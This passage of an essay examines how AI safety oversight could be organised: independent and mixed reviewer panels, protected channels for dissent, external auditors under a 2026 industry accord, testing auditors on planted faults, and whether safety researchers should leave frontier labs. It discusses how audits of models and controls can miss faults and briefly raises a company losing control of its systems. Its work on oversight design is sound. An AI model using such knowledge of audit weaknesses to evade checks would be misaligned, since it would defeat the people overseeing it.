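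Independent judgment takes more work than it seems to, because every reviewer has to read the whole file before the meeting instead of relying on one colleague who has. In a team of six, people may also recognise each other's opinions even without names, so a newcomer who disagrees with the boss gets less protection than intended. Discussion afterwards is still useful for correcting simple mistakes, such as the misread proposals in *TASTE*. If the team records judgments both before and after discussion, it can later check whether discussion improves them.

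Mixing backgrounds can lower c, but an outsider may know less about the subject. Suppose a specialist can be paired with either a second specialist, whose errors correlate with the first one's at 0.8, or an outsider, whose errors correlate at 0.3. Averaging the two specialists' estimates reduces the variance to 0.90 times that of one specialist. Pairing with the outsider does as well even if the outsider's typical error is 34% larger than a specialist's. If it is more than 46% larger, a simple average is worse than the first specialist's estimate alone. Online workers' errors in the key-pressing study were about 50% larger than the academics', so a member of the public would probably make a poor second reviewer, while a security engineer or a nuclear safety analyst might make a good one. The strongest objection to mixed panels is that nobody can tell in advance how large an outsider's errors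 will be. The team can avoid this problem by using outsiders to list failure modes, where a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to dismiss.

A protected route for dissent lets staff take a warning past their own manager. It would have helped Lochridge, whom OceanGate fired, more than Boisjoly, who made his case in full to people with the power to stop the launch. The route therefore has to lead to somebody who can delay a release and who must answer in writing. Its main drawback is the time spent on false alarms, and if there are many, managers may start approving releases over every objection out of habit. If dissenters name a failure mode, a probability and a date, their warnings can be scored. But requiring this would have excluded Boisjoly, who had no data to quantify his concern, and the OpenAI testers, who could say only that the model felt slightly off, so it seems better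 to ask for these details but keep them optional.

For senior people, the feedback account implies almost the reverse of common practice. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that junior reviewers check technical details such as proofs while senior ones judge a paper's importance and the broader picture, where they consider seniors' expertise extremely important. This is their opinion, and the experiment didn't test it. Proofs have clear standards of correctness, and a veteran has had thousands of chances to learn from mistakes in them, but few people ever find out whether their judgments of importance were right.

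An alignment team that relied on experience where feedback is good would give veterans the most say on questions such as whether a training run is going wrong or whether the code for a test leaks the answers. The drawback is that its highest-paid people would spend their time on checking. Somebody would also still have to decide whether a model is safe to release, which is a very fuzzy judgment. Giving that decision to a panel wouldn't make its members better informed, and a senior person may be easier to hold responsible.

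### External auditors

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for outside review. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers. Companies set up internal controls on their models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator does the same, and a board committee receives reports from the other three layers. The committee could be the final place for staff to take dissent, if they can reach it without going through the people they are criticising.

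On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for the controls need not be in place until 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no agreed standard to check against. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

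Very little is public about who may serve as the auditor. According to Mascellino's summary, the accord requires the auditor to be independent and external. Neither the summary nor the Reuters story mentions qualifications such as years of experience, professional credentials or past results. The companies may set their own requirements when they hire. If they follow ordinary practice, they will look for well-known firms with senior staff, but Callaham and Tercier found that credentials of this kind were poor predictors of how well reviewers did their work.

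Planted faults would be a better test. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes calibrating journal reviewers on test manuscripts, and a company could do something similar by giving candidates a model or a set of controls with known flaws. The results would also help estimate how many real faults an audit missed. If an auditor finds three of nine planted faults and four real ones, and the real ones are equally hard to spot, there were about 12 real faults and about eight remain.

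This test, like the hazard-spotting tests in mining and construction, would favour people who know the failures their industry already recognises. Building convincing faults also takes skilled people away from other work. The company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, and may prefer one who finds little. Publishing the auditor's results on the planted faults would make that preference easier to notice.

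### Whether safety researchers should leave the companies

Outside reviewers need experience with the newest AI systems, and most people who have it work for the companies that build them. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, urges them to work elsewhere. He argues that the companies' safety work does not slow a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He is also recruiting researchers for organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded.

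Bengio concedes that people inside AI companies have far more information and resources than the public. For foresight, that is a strong reason to stay. In the accident cases, the useful warnings came mostly from people who had recently handled what failed. Someone who leaves an AI company loses access to its unreleased models, and their knowledge of the older ones will go out of date.

Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton reports that colleagues give another reason for staying, which is the fear that less conscientious people would replace them. Neither Benton nor Bengio offers evidence about what happens to a company's safety work after such departures, and such evidence would be hard to collect.

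The best argument that leaving improves foresight is that a stake in the result distorts judgment. Bengio writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his work was harmless. He was among the most eminent people in the field at the time. One person's confession can't show how common this error is, but colleagues in the same position would share it, and the panel formula implies that adding more of them would not remove it. Reviewers with a different employer might not share it, although people who have left a company in protest may have a bias of their own.

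Bengio also writes that AI researchers predicted most of the current harms years or even decades ago. That may be true, but like the accident investigators, he doesn't count the false alarms.

Much of the dispute is about whether working at these companies speeds up the race, which evidence on foresight can't settle. Where experience is most useful is a narrower question, and the answer depends heavily on access to the models. Benton complains that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and wants companies to disclose more and submit to independent assessment. An experienced researcher at an outside evaluator who can test a model before its release keeps most of what made their judgment valuable, and no longer answers to the people who want to release it. If the researcher sees only what the public sees, their experience will be out of date within a few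 model generations.
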